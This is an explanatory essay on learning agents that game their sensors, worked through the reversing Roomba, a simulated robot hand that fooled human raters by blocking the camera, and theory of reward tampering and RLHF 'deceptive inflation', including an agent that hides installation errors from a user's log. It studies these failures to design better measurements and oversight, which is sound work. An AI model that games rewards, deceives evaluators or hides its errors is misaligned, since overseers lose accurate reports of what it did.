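# Documented cases of learning agents gaming physical and camera sensors

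## How an agent's score depends on its sensors

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and is adjusted, by training or search, to score better. In robotics the score usually depends on a sensor, such as a bumper switch, a camera or a force gauge. The designer cares about collisions, clean floors or a firm grasp, but the program that computes the score has only the sensor's readings. An agent can therefore improve the readings without improving what the designer cares about. A robot vacuum reportedly did this by learning to drive backwards, since it had no bumpers on its back to detect collisions. Sensor gaming is behaviour that improves the measured score through a gap or fault in the measurement, without achieving what the designer wanted. It is a form of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as meeting the letter of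 an objective without producing the intended outcome.

### Training and search

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step its policy, usually a neural network, takes in some information about the surroundings and picks an action, and a program returns a number called the reward. Training then changes the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. The aim is to increase the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, which has no term for what the designer intended. Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

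Evolutionary search doesn't need step-by-step rewards. It uses a fitness function to score each candidate in a population, which may consist of robot controllers, body plans or circuits. It then copies the better ones with random changes and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a walking robot whose fitness is the distance it covers before falling.

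Both methods keep whatever scores well, intended or not, and the unintended solution is often easier to find. Karl Sims saw this in 1994 with simulated creatures whose fitness was their average ground speed over ten seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because falling is fast and much easier to evolve than walking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong objective can do more damage as learning algorithms improve, because a strong learner may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss.

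### From the state of the world to the measured cost

Many of the cases involve a cost, a number that stands for harm or risk. Write $s$ for the state of the world, including the robot's own position and speed, and $a$ for the action. The harm the designer cares about is the true cost, $c(s, a)$. The computer never receives it. It receives a sensor reading

$$o = h(s, a),$$

where $h$ describes how the instrument responds, and from the reading it computes a measured cost

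$$\hat{c} = f(o).$$

Suppose a robot arm has a pressure pad on one fingertip, and the program assigns a penalty of 1 whenever the pad reads above a threshold. Then $o$ is the pressure on the pad, $f$ is the threshold test, and $c$ is damage to whatever the arm is handling. If the arm crushes an object with its knuckle, $c$ is large but $\hat{c}$ is zero. A coverage gap is a set of situations like this, in which harm can occur but the sensor gives no signal.

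The agent's actions enter this chain in more than one place. The simplest is through position. The arm's pose determines which part touches the object, and a robot's heading determines what its camera records, even if the agent isn't moving in order to sense anything. Engineers use the term *active perception* for choosing actions partly for the sensory evidence they will bring. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) contrasts this with the ordinary case of a mobile robot whose images change merely because it is following a route.

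An agent's movement can also affect its score, because sensors fail at extremes. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built such failures into two simulated robots. The four-legged "Ant" receives a spurious bonus when contact force and forward speed are both high, imitating a motion sensor driven past its range. "HalfCheetah" receives one when it runs fast with its front end close to the ground, imitating the failure of an optical-flow sensor, which estimates speed from the way an image shifts. Under standard training, both robots learned to trigger the bonus. This shows that an agent can find such faults through its own motion, but because the researchers planted them, it does not show how often they occur in real sensors.

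Sometimes the agent can also control the sensor. In a standard hypothetical example, a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras. The example comes from a 2016 paper by Amodei and co-authors, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells it.

An agent may also rearrange what lies in front of a sensor without touching the sensor itself. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a floor of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. A simple sensor counted the squares that did not read as dirty, and dirt under a rug read as clean. Osei first compared two hand-written policies over 20 layouts. The policy that covered the dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of nothing, while the one that cleaned as intended scored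 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 patches on average. A network then trained on the sensor's score alone, on a single layout, and finished with a score of 23 and no dirt in the bin.

The agent's policy partly determines the sensor's reading, so it also partly determines which sensor errors occur. This separates sensor gaming from ordinary noise. Random errors tend to average out over many trials, but the agent can repeat an error tied to a particular situation by returning to that situation, and training reinforces this when the error raises the score. When the error is a false alarm that lowers the score, the agent learns to avoid the situation.

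### Penalties, limits and the multiplier

One of the two main ways designers use a measured cost is to subtract it from the reward, so the agent trains on $r - \lambda\hat{c}$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because it sets how much harm to accept for a given gain in task success, which few designers could specify in advance.

The second way is to state a limit. The agent maximises expected reward while its expected total measured cost, $J_{\hat{c}}(\pi)$, stays at or below a number $d$:

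$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\hat{c}}(\pi) \le d.$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. The usual method of solution brings the penalty back with a weight that moves. It looks for a balance point of

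$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_{\hat{c}}(\pi) - d),$$

and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the typical approach. In practice training alternates between two steps. With $\lambda$ held still, the policy improves on $r - \lambda\hat{c}$. Then the program compares the recent total cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

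$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_{\hat{c}} - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With a limit of 25, a measured total of 40 and a step size of 0.01, $\lambda$ goes up by 0.15. If the total drops to 10, $\lambda$ comes down by the same amount. Kushwaha and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a price on violating the constraint, and the update works like a price, rising while the agent overspends and falling when it has room to spare. The adjustment lags behind the policy, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and costs can swing above and below the limit as a result. Much research goes into damping those swings.

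All of that work concerns how well training holds $\hat{c}$ to its limit. The true cost is a different matter. Its expected total splits into two parts:

$$J_c(\pi) = J_{\hat{c}}(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t (c_t - \hat{c}_t)\Bigr].$$

The constraint limits only the harm that the sensor measures, not the harm it misses. If the pressure-pad arm learns to do all its pressing with the knuckle, the measured total falls to zero, which satisfies the limit, and the update lowers $\lambda$ towards zero. The training log then looks the same as that of a robot that has learned to be gentle. Tightening the limit may even make the problem worse, because a smaller $d$ pushes $\lambda$ up while the agent still presses with the fingertip, and a higher $\lambda$ strengthens the incentive to press with the knuckle instead.

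A designer who knew that the sensor was never off by more than a small $\varepsilon$ per step would still have a guarantee, because the second part would be at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. But the errors that matter are rarely small everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers an assumption of this kind for rewards and rejects it because all its examples violate it. In the bad states, the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero.

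Osei's grid shows the effect of a cost with no loopholes. Osei added a fixed penalty, with $\lambda = 2$, for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still undelivered. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, with the same sensor score of 23 as before. Osei proves that in this grid the gain in sensor score equals the number of true disposals plus the total cost, so a hard cap on the cost would guarantee a minimum of real cleaning. I would not read much into the size of the improvement, because the new agent also trained for longer and drew half of every training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

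Osei's program read the cost from the simulator's own record of events, which a robot in a real kitchen does not have.

### Misreading and tampering

An agent can exploit a sensor in two ways, which need different fixes. It can act in situations where the unaltered sensor gives a wrong reading, as in the knuckle case, or it can tamper with the sensor or the channel that carries its reading. A second pressure pad would fix the knuckle case but would do little against an agent that can unplug both pads.

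Everitt and colleagues (2017) treat sensor faults and reward tampering together. They give each state a true reward and an observed reward, linked by a "corruption function" that can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot stands in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, an agent hijacks its reward channel. They model both as states in which the observed reward differs from the true one.

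If every pattern of corruption is possible, no policy's worst-case shortfall can be less than half that of the worst available policy. This is because any world with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror world in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1 - r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same numbers in both. Over $t$ steps, a policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. So neither an agent nor a designer reading the same log can tell from observed reward alone whether standing in the shower is good. They need other knowledge, such as a set of states where the sensor is known to be reliable or a second source of information.

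*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into reward, from tampering with its input. It models the observation as $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ describes how the observation relates to the features of the world that matter for the task. Some variation in $\Theta_t$ is normal, such as when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers with the input when it pushes $\Theta_t$ outside the range the designer intended. An agent that visits a state the reward function overvalues, while leaving that relationship intact, is gaming the reward function without tampering.

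They define input tampering more broadly than as a change to the instrument. They count holding a picture up in front of the camera as tampering, even though the camera still works normally. Under the narrower definition, that is a misreading, and only a picture taped to the lens would be tampering. The shower is hard to classify for the opposite reason, because the robot only moves to a new spot, but the water there alters the sensor's electronics.

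Everitt and colleagues also point out that a robot has some incentive not to blind the camera that scores it if it steers by the same camera, because it would lose useful information. That incentive disappears if the scoring program has a separate camera.

Neither kind of behaviour requires an intention to deceive. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution has no foresight or intentions, yet it readily produces these exploits. The tampering paper defines an "instrumental goal" in purely causal terms, as an event that the agent can bring about and that increases its observed reward. Bringing about such an event may or may not take sophisticated reasoning, and the paper cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often precedes comprehension. Words like "cheat" and "fool", common in accounts of these cases, describe how the result looks to a person.

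### Where the recorded cases come from

Readers learn of most of the well-known cases through two collections. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of about 30 examples of specification gaming in April 2018, drawing on several earlier lists, and invited more examples through an online form. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet, has columns for title, description, authors and source. The sources include journal articles, a GitHub issue and a YouTube video, so the quality of the evidence varies widely between entries.

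The other collection is the survey by Lehman and colleagues, who asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and printed 32 as a "greatest hits". The people who supplied the stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand and better evidence than hearsay. About a dozen rows of the spreadsheet give the survey as their source, so a case that appears in both collections does not have two independent sources.

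Neither collection can show how common the behaviour is. Calculating a frequency requires a count of all the runs in which gaming could have happened, and the spreadsheet doesn't record how many runs were tried or how many went as planned. The 32 published stories out of 90 aren't a rate either, because all 90 were surprises. Striking cases get retold, but dull ones go unreported because, as Lehman and colleagues observe, researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on. The true rate could therefore be well above or well below what the lists suggest.

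Some recent work does check a known number of runs for reward hacking. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, ran automated detectors over 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, though the resulting count depends on what the detectors can recognise. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known exploits in test environments so that a program can check with certainty whether a language model used one. It says the ability to measure reward hacking across models and tasks is still limited. Neither paper gives a rate for physical sensors on working robots. The evidence for those is a set of individual cases, and the source for the most famous one is a social-media post.

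## The robot vacuum that learned to drive backwards

In November 2018, Custard Smingleigh posted on Twitter about connecting a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum so that it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The reward scheme encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. Smingleigh wrote that the Roomba "learnt to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back." *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the post in full.

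### How good the evidence is

Smingleigh's account is first-hand but only three sentences long. It leaves out the learning algorithm, the network's inputs, the training time and how the program measured speed. It also doesn't give the number of runs, so the robot may have learned this once or every time. The spreadsheet's column for videos and images is blank for this case, and the only original source listed is the post itself. No log or code is available to check.

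The explanation after "because" is Smingleigh's own. It is sensible, but Smingleigh doesn't report testing it in the post, for example by attaching a switch to the back of the robot and training it again.

The spreadsheet credits a Tumblr blog for the pointer to the post. Later lists have copied the quotation from the spreadsheet unchanged, so they add no evidence. Paraphrases can add details that Smingleigh never gave. For example, the post does not mention the robot crashing into furniture or how often it hit anything while reversing, so a version in which the vacuum smashes its way backwards around the room goes beyond the source. So does a version in which it "realised" that its back was unprotected.

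The set-up is plausible. Roombas manufactured after October 2005 have a serial interface that, according to iRobot, lets an outside program read the sensors and control the motors. Soon after the interface was released, a project called *RoombaNet* put a small Linux computer on top of a Roomba to control it with a neural network. Smingleigh wrote only "my Roomba", so the model is unknown, and about thirteen years' worth of models supported this connection. Their sensors differ, but the story depends only on the contact bumper being limited to the front half, as it is on Roombas.

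### A robot built to drive forwards

iRobot (2015) describes one such robot in detail in its interface specification for the Create 2, a programmable machine based on the Roomba 600. The bumper supplies two bits of information, one for a bump on the left and one for a bump on the right. Each is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. If the back of the robot hits a table leg, both stay at 0.

Most of the other sensors that could detect trouble also face forwards. Six infrared "light bumpers" detect nearby obstacles before contact. According to *Light bumpers are funny*, by the owner of a 600-series Roomba, they run from about 40 degrees left of straight ahead to 64 degrees right. That leaves roughly 256 degrees of the robot's edge without one, including the whole back half. Four cliff sensors point down at the floor to detect stairs, and iRobot labels them left, front left, front right and right.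 A "stasis" sensor on a small caster wheel returns 1 when the robot is making forward progress. In reverse it always returns 0, whether the robot is moving freely or jammed against a wall.

The motors accept the same range of speeds forwards and backwards. A program sends a drive command with a speed between −500 and 500 millimetres per second, where a negative number means reverse. A network choosing speeds can therefore select reverse as easily as forward.

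Reversing also bypasses most of the robot's protection against falls. An outside program can drive the wheels in Safe mode or Full mode. In Safe mode, the robot stops its motors if it detects a cliff while moving forwards, or while reversing in a turn tighter than its own radius, presumably because the front then swings out over new floor. It doesn't stop for a cliff when it backs up in a straight line. A sensor that detects a dropped wheel still works, but by the time it triggers, the robot is already going over the edge. Full mode switches off both protections.

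A Roomba might also learn to reverse because of its cliff protection. Cliff sensors can mistake a dark carpet for a drop. In Safe mode, a robot driving forwards onto a black rug could stop and switch to a mode in which the outside program cannot drive it. A robot backing straight onto the same rug would keep going. A network rewarded for speed might then learn to drive backwards even without a bumper penalty. Nothing in the post suggests that this happened, but a test with a rear bumper would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

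### Why a larger penalty does not help

Suppose that the reward at each step is

$$r = v - \lambda b,$$

where $v$ is speed in metres per second, regardless of direction, and $b$ is 1 if the front bumper is pressed and 0 if not. This is the fixed-penalty form of reward, with the bumper as the measured cost. All the numbers that follow are invented. The robot moves at 0.30 metres per second in either direction and hits something on 5 steps out of 100 in either direction. Forward driving then earns $0.30 - 0.05\lambda$ per step on average, while reversing earns 0.30.

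The difference is $0.05\lambda$, so reversing scores higher for every $\lambda$ above zero, and doubling $\lambda$ doubles its advantage. The robot has the same number of collisions in both directions, but the penalty applies only when it drives forward.

A designer who raises $\lambda$ presumably wants the robot to drive more carefully. Suppose it can also go forwards at 0.20 metres per second and hit something on only 1 step in 100. The average rewards per step are then:

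| Weight $\lambda$ | Fast forward | Careful forward | Fast reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The penalty works as intended when the robot drives forwards, with careful driving scoring higher than fast driving once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5. But driving fast in reverse scores higher than careful forward driving at every penalty weight, even though it causes five times as many collisions.

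A high penalty can even create the problem. If the robot is slower in reverse, at 0.25 metres per second, driving forwards fast earns more reward until the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds 1, after which reversing earns more. A designer who started with a low weight, saw the robot drive forwards and bump into things, and then raised the penalty would see it switch direction and the recorded bumps disappear.

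The network can learn this without representing where its bumper is, because some forward moves bring a penalty and no reverse move does.

Assuming equal collision rates in both directions is generous to reversing. If the network uses the light bumpers to steer, they give no warning of obstacles behind the robot, which will probably hit more of them in reverse. The measured penalty would still be zero, because the bumper does not register rear collisions. If the bumper went all the way round and the light bumpers still faced only forwards, the extra collisions would count, and the penalty would favour driving forwards.

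The post doesn't rule out a second fault, in the speed measurement. The Create 2 has encoders that measure how far its wheels turn. If the reward program calculated speed from those readings, a robot pressed backwards against a sofa with its wheels slipping would earn the full speed reward and no penalty.

### Three possible repairs

One option is to penalise reverse driving. The Create 2 already reports distance travelled backwards as a negative number, so a program could keep the minus sign when it calculates speed. In the example, fast reverse would then earn −0.30 per step instead of 0.30. This only detects the direction of travel, so the robot could still hit things with its back or sides while turning without penalty. It also discourages useful reversing. A Roomba normally responds to a bump by backing away or changing course, and a robot in a narrow dead end may only be able to get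 out by reversing.

Removing the reverse command does not reliably stop a robot from driving backwards. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a Lego robot, described by Peter Vamplew in 2004, that could only turn left, turn right or move forward. It was rewarded for staying on a track. Instead of following the track round a curve, the robot learned to back up along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns. Rewarding the forward action eventually fixed the problem.

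Manufacturers use a less drastic restriction. iRobot's *Create 3 Safety Overrides* describes a "backup limit" on the Create 3, a later robot that also has cliff sensors only at the front. The robot may reverse briefly after driving forwards, because it has just checked that floor for drops. If it goes too far, it brakes and cannot reverse again until it has driven forwards for a while. If someone picks it up and puts it down elsewhere, the limit applies at once. Eufy's *Why Can't My RoboVac Go Backward Continuously* describes a similar rule. When the vacuum isn't cleaning, holding down the "back" button moves it only a short distance at a time, in case a child or pet is pressing the button near a ledge. During cleaning, it can reverse continuously.

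Both rules exist to prevent falls. On Smingleigh's robot, the Create 3 limit would also prevent many rear collisions, because the robot would back only over floor it had just crossed. It could still hit a cat that had walked in behind it. The limit would also leave a new loophole in the reward, since the robot could drive back and forth along one clear strip of floor, earning the speed reward and hitting nothing, without learning to navigate.

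The second repair is a rear bumper, which would detect collisions directly when the robot reverses. If it works as well as the front one, fast driving earns $0.30 - 0.05\lambda$ in both directions, and a $\lambda$ above 2.5 favours careful driving. Of the three repairs, this one restricts useful movement least, though it would penalise harmless contact, such as backing gently into a curtain. It would miss a shelf edge that passes above the bumper, a touch too light to close the switch and a flight of stairs. The Create 2 interface lacks the earlier Create's digital inputs, so the owner would have to wire the switch to the computer running the network.

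Even a slightly worse rear bumper leaves some incentive to drive backwards. Suppose it misses one collision in five. At $\lambda = 3$, fast reverse earns 0.18 per step, careful forward driving 0.17 and fast forward driving 0.15. Raising $\lambda$ to 4 puts careful driving ahead. A larger penalty can therefore make up for the missed collisions in this example, but it could not if the bumper registered no rear collisions at all.

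The third repair is to infer collisions from the current drawn by each wheel motor, which the Create 2 reports. The current rises when the robot pushes against something heavy, whether it is driving forwards or backwards, and measuring it needs no new parts. But a light object, such as a vase that tips over easily, may barely change the current. Thick carpet and door sills can also raise it without a collision, so a low threshold would discourage the robot from crossing between rooms, while a high one would let it push furniture around slowly.

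Wheel slip is harder to detect on this robot. The program has to compare how far the wheels have turned with how far the robot has moved, and the Create 2 has little that measures the robot's own movement in reverse. Its stasis sensor is useless in that direction, and its encoders can't sense which way a wheel is turning, so they count according to the commanded direction. The distance reading comes from the wheels, so it would not reveal slip either, and iRobot (2021) notes in a later edition of the specification that this reading was wrong in firmware before version 3.3.0. The Create 3 has better sensors for this. In its hardware overview, iRobot lists an optical sensor that tracks movement over the floor and an inertial unit that measures the robot's motion, as well as wheel encoders and current sensors. These could reveal slip in either direction, but not a collision in which the robot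 knocks something over and keeps moving without slipping.

A robot without a rear sensor can also avoid obstacles behind it by remembering what it saw on the way. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with only a forward-facing depth camera. Its network learned to keep a compact memory of the terrain and use it to walk backwards over high steps and wide gaps. The researchers could not guarantee how far back the memory reached. Such a memory would give Smingleigh's Roomba the information needed to avoid a chair, but the reward would still not encourage the network to use it.

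### A layout designed for another program

The Roomba's sensor layout suits the program it came with. Joe Jones, the robot's inventor, outlines a basic version of that program in *Don't Fear the Robot* (2020), with a "Cruise" behaviour that constantly drives forwards and an "Escape" behaviour. A robot run this way mostly drives forwards, so most of its collisions happen at the front, where the bumper is. The bumper doesn't cover the back, but the program rarely makes the robot reverse.

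Smingleigh replaced the program but kept the bumper, whose readings were now used to score a policy that could choose its own direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the original program drives forwards 95% of the time and collides at the same rate in both directions. The bumper then registers 95% of all collisions, and a tester would reasonably call it a good collision sensor. Once the new policy drives only in reverse, the same bumper registers none. The first test could not have predicted this, because its result depended on how the old program drove as well as on the bumper. A useful test would have had to drive the robot into obstacles in every direction the network could command.

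## The simulated gripper that only appeared to grasp an object

Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object. People judging the video mistook this for a grasp. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports the episode in one sentence and a short animation, as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators".

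A switch measured the Roomba's collisions. In the gripper experiment, the instrument was a camera and a person together, so the function $h$ that turns the state of the world into a reading includes the person's interpretation of the picture.

### What OpenAI published

The post, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, announced a method for training agents from human comparisons that OpenAI had developed with DeepMind. It describes the gripper under the heading "Challenges". The account is first-hand and includes an animation of the behaviour, which is more than Smingleigh's post offers. But the post doesn't specify how many comparisons, raters or training runs there were, where the camera was, what information the policy received, or how often the hand managed a real grasp.

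The accompanying paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), doesn't fill these gaps. It describes eight simulated robot tasks, none of which involves grasping. The closest is one in which an arm has to bring a green dot near a red one. The gripper presumably learned by the method in the paper, but neither document confirms that its settings were the same.

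Retellings have added details. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, write that the hand was supposed to grasp a ball and that evaluators "sometimes" believed it had. OpenAI's text mentions only "items" and does not specify how often the raters were wrong.

### From comparisons to a reward

The method has three parts, which run at the same time. The policy acts in the simulator, and its behaviour is recorded. A program picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". A reward model, which is a neural network that predicts what people will prefer, trains on these answers. The policy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

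The reward model gives a number $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each observation and action. If $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95.

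In 2017 the method was attractive because it needed little human time. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per task to train agents that nearly matched those trained on the true reward. They used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, with mixed results. Raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

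People therefore judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The reward model scored the rest, so any mistake it learned from the raters applied to far more behaviour than they saw.

### What a single camera loses

In a pinhole camera, all light passes through one point. An object at a sideways distance $X$ from the camera's axis and a distance $Z$ in front of it appears in the image at

$$x = \frac{fX}{Z},$$

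where $f$ is the distance from the pinhole to the image. Suppose that an object is at $X = 0.10$ m and $Z = 1.0$ m, and a gripper is at $X = 0.08$ m and $Z = 0.8$ m. The object appears at $0.10f/1.0 = 0.10f$ and the gripper at $0.08f/0.8 = 0.10f$. They are in the same place in the picture and about 20 cm apart in the room.

A gripper anywhere on the straight line from the camera's pinhole to the object covers part of the object in the image, just as the fingers do in a real grasp seen from the front.

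The false grasp is also easier to find by trial and error. Suppose a real grasp requires the gripper to be within 1 cm of the right depth, while the picture looks convincing at any depth from 0.8 m to 1.0 m. The convincing range is then 20 cm, ten times the 2 cm range that works. The false grasp also carries no risk of knocking the object over.

A picture contains some information about depth. The gripper looks 25% larger at 0.8 m than at 1.0 m, but this helps only a rater who knows how large it should look. Movement is more revealing, because an object that the gripper isn't holding stays behind when the gripper lifts. But a clip of one or two seconds may end before the gripper lifts, and training gives a policy little incentive to lift if it already gets reward for the overlap.

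### How the raters' mistake became a reward

Suppose that raters cannot tell a real grasp from a false one, in which the gripper hovers in front of the object, and that they prefer either to a clear miss 90% of the time. If we ignore the allowance for random answers, the reward model fits these choices by giving both kinds of grasp a total reward $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ higher than a miss. If the policy's attempts at a real grasp succeed half the time and otherwise end in a clear miss, they average 1.1 more than a miss. Hovering gets 2.2 more every time, so training favours it.

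Giving the reward model better information would not have prevented this. In the paper's robot tasks, the model received the simulator's observations, while the raters watched video. If the gripper's reward model received the coordinates of the hand and the object, its input included the 20 cm gap. The raters' choices would still have trained it to score a gap in that direction as highly as a grasp.

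The method's safeguards address other kinds of error. The allowance for random answers suits a rater who occasionally presses the wrong key, but a false grasp misleads careful raters in the same direction each time, so further comparisons only reinforce the model's error. The method also used several reward models and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Models trained on the same mistaken choices would probably make similar predictions about the false grasp, so clips of it would be unlikely to be selected again.

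Collecting comparisons throughout training prevents one type of exploit. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A person who saw those rallies could have corrected the reward model. In the gripper case, people did judge new clips during training, but they would again mistake the behavior for grasping.

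The paper's instructions to raters included "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This helps when a rater knows that something is out of sight, such as a pendulum beyond the edge of the screen. But raters who saw the false grasp would have believed they were witnessing a real one, so they would have had no reason to press "can't tell".

The team did recognise that raters miss things. It removed the penalty for large torques from the standard robot tasks because people can't see torques in a video. This made the comparison with human feedback fairer, but it would be a poor solution for a real robot, whose motors can overheat from large torques that raters can't see.

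### The white lines

OpenAI says it addressed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The post doesn't explain how the team placed the lines or whether it retrained the hand from scratch. It also doesn't give success rates with and without the lines, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Such a line has to show how far the gripper is from the camera. Suppose that the camera looks horizontally from 0.5 m above a table. A point at height $k$ above the table and distance $Z$ appears $f(0.5 - k)/Z$ below the centre of the image. An object on the table at 1.0 m appears at $0.5f$, and a gripper 0.1 m above the table at 0.8 m also appears at $0.4f/0.8 = 0.5f$. Lines painted across the table would mark the object's distance but not the gripper's. A vertical line from the gripper down to the table would work better, because its foot would appear at $0.5f/0.8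 = 0.625f$, lower in the image than the object, showing that the gripper is nearer to the camera.

That line would be almost useless with a camera looking straight down. An overhead camera doesn't show height, so a hand hovering above the object could appear to grasp it. Directly below the camera, a vertical line appears as a point, and the hand covers it. A cue has to show the dimension that the camera's view loses. Even then, it shows only where the hand is, not whether its fingers have closed.

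A second camera is a more general remedy. For a camera 0.10 m to the side of the first, the formula becomes $x = f(X - 0.10)/Z$. The object then appears at 0 and the gripper at $-0.025f$, which are 20 pixels apart if $f$ is 800 pixels. The gripper could still block one of the views, but it can't line up with the object in both unless it is at the object.

Another remedy is to check the result of the grasp, so that a hand merely placed in front of the object doesn't count as a success. *QT-Opt* (2018) used a program to compare two pictures of a bin, one taken with the robot's arm out of view and the other taken after the arm had tried to drop its object there.

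### A theory of raters who see part of the scene

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this kind of failure and mentions the robot hand as an early example. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that grew out of the 2017 work and that developers now widely use to train language models.

In their model, the agent produces a sequence of states $\vec s$ with a true value $G(\vec s)$. The rater sees only an observation $O(\vec s)$ and forms a belief $B$, a probability for each sequence that might have produced it. The rater then judges the observation by its average value under that belief:

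$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\vec s))}\bigl[G(\vec s')\bigr].$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average of $G$ under a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. If each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, meaning one that looks best.

The rater's overestimation error is $E^+ = \max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$, and $\bar E^+(\pi)$ is its average under a policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if

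$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference is the policy that is truly best, so the agent must both cause more overestimation than that policy would and look better than it.

In the paper's example, an agent installing software on a user's computer has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, which needs the driver. The user sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally or add a command that suppresses error messages. The following numbers come from the paper's formulas, with a 50% chance that the installation works and a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure. A user who sees no message about CUDA thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

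| What happens | Log entry for CUDA | True value | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation fails openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | None | −5 | −2 |
| Agent doesn't try | None | 1 | −2 |

An agent that reports errors has a true average value and an apparent value of 3.5. An agent that hides them has a true value of 3.0 but an apparent value of 4.5, an overestimation of 1.5, so RLHF selects for hiding errors.

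A user's suspicion gives only limited protection. If the user is 80% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, the silent log has an expected value of $0.8 \times (-5) + 0.2 \times 1 = -3.8$, which is still better than −4 for an open error. Honest logging has the higher value only when the user is more than five-sixths sure.

Suspicion would not have helped with the gripper. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and a rater who sees the hand over the object believes with probability $q$ that it is holding it. Hovering then has an apparent value of $q$, while real attempts that succeed half the time have an apparent value of $0.5q$. Hovering looks twice as good for every $q$ above zero, because the rater's doubts reduce the value of real and false grasps by the same proportion. In the software example, a successful installation prints a message that a hidden failure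 can't produce, but a successful grasp seen from one camera angle had no such mark until OpenAI added the lines.

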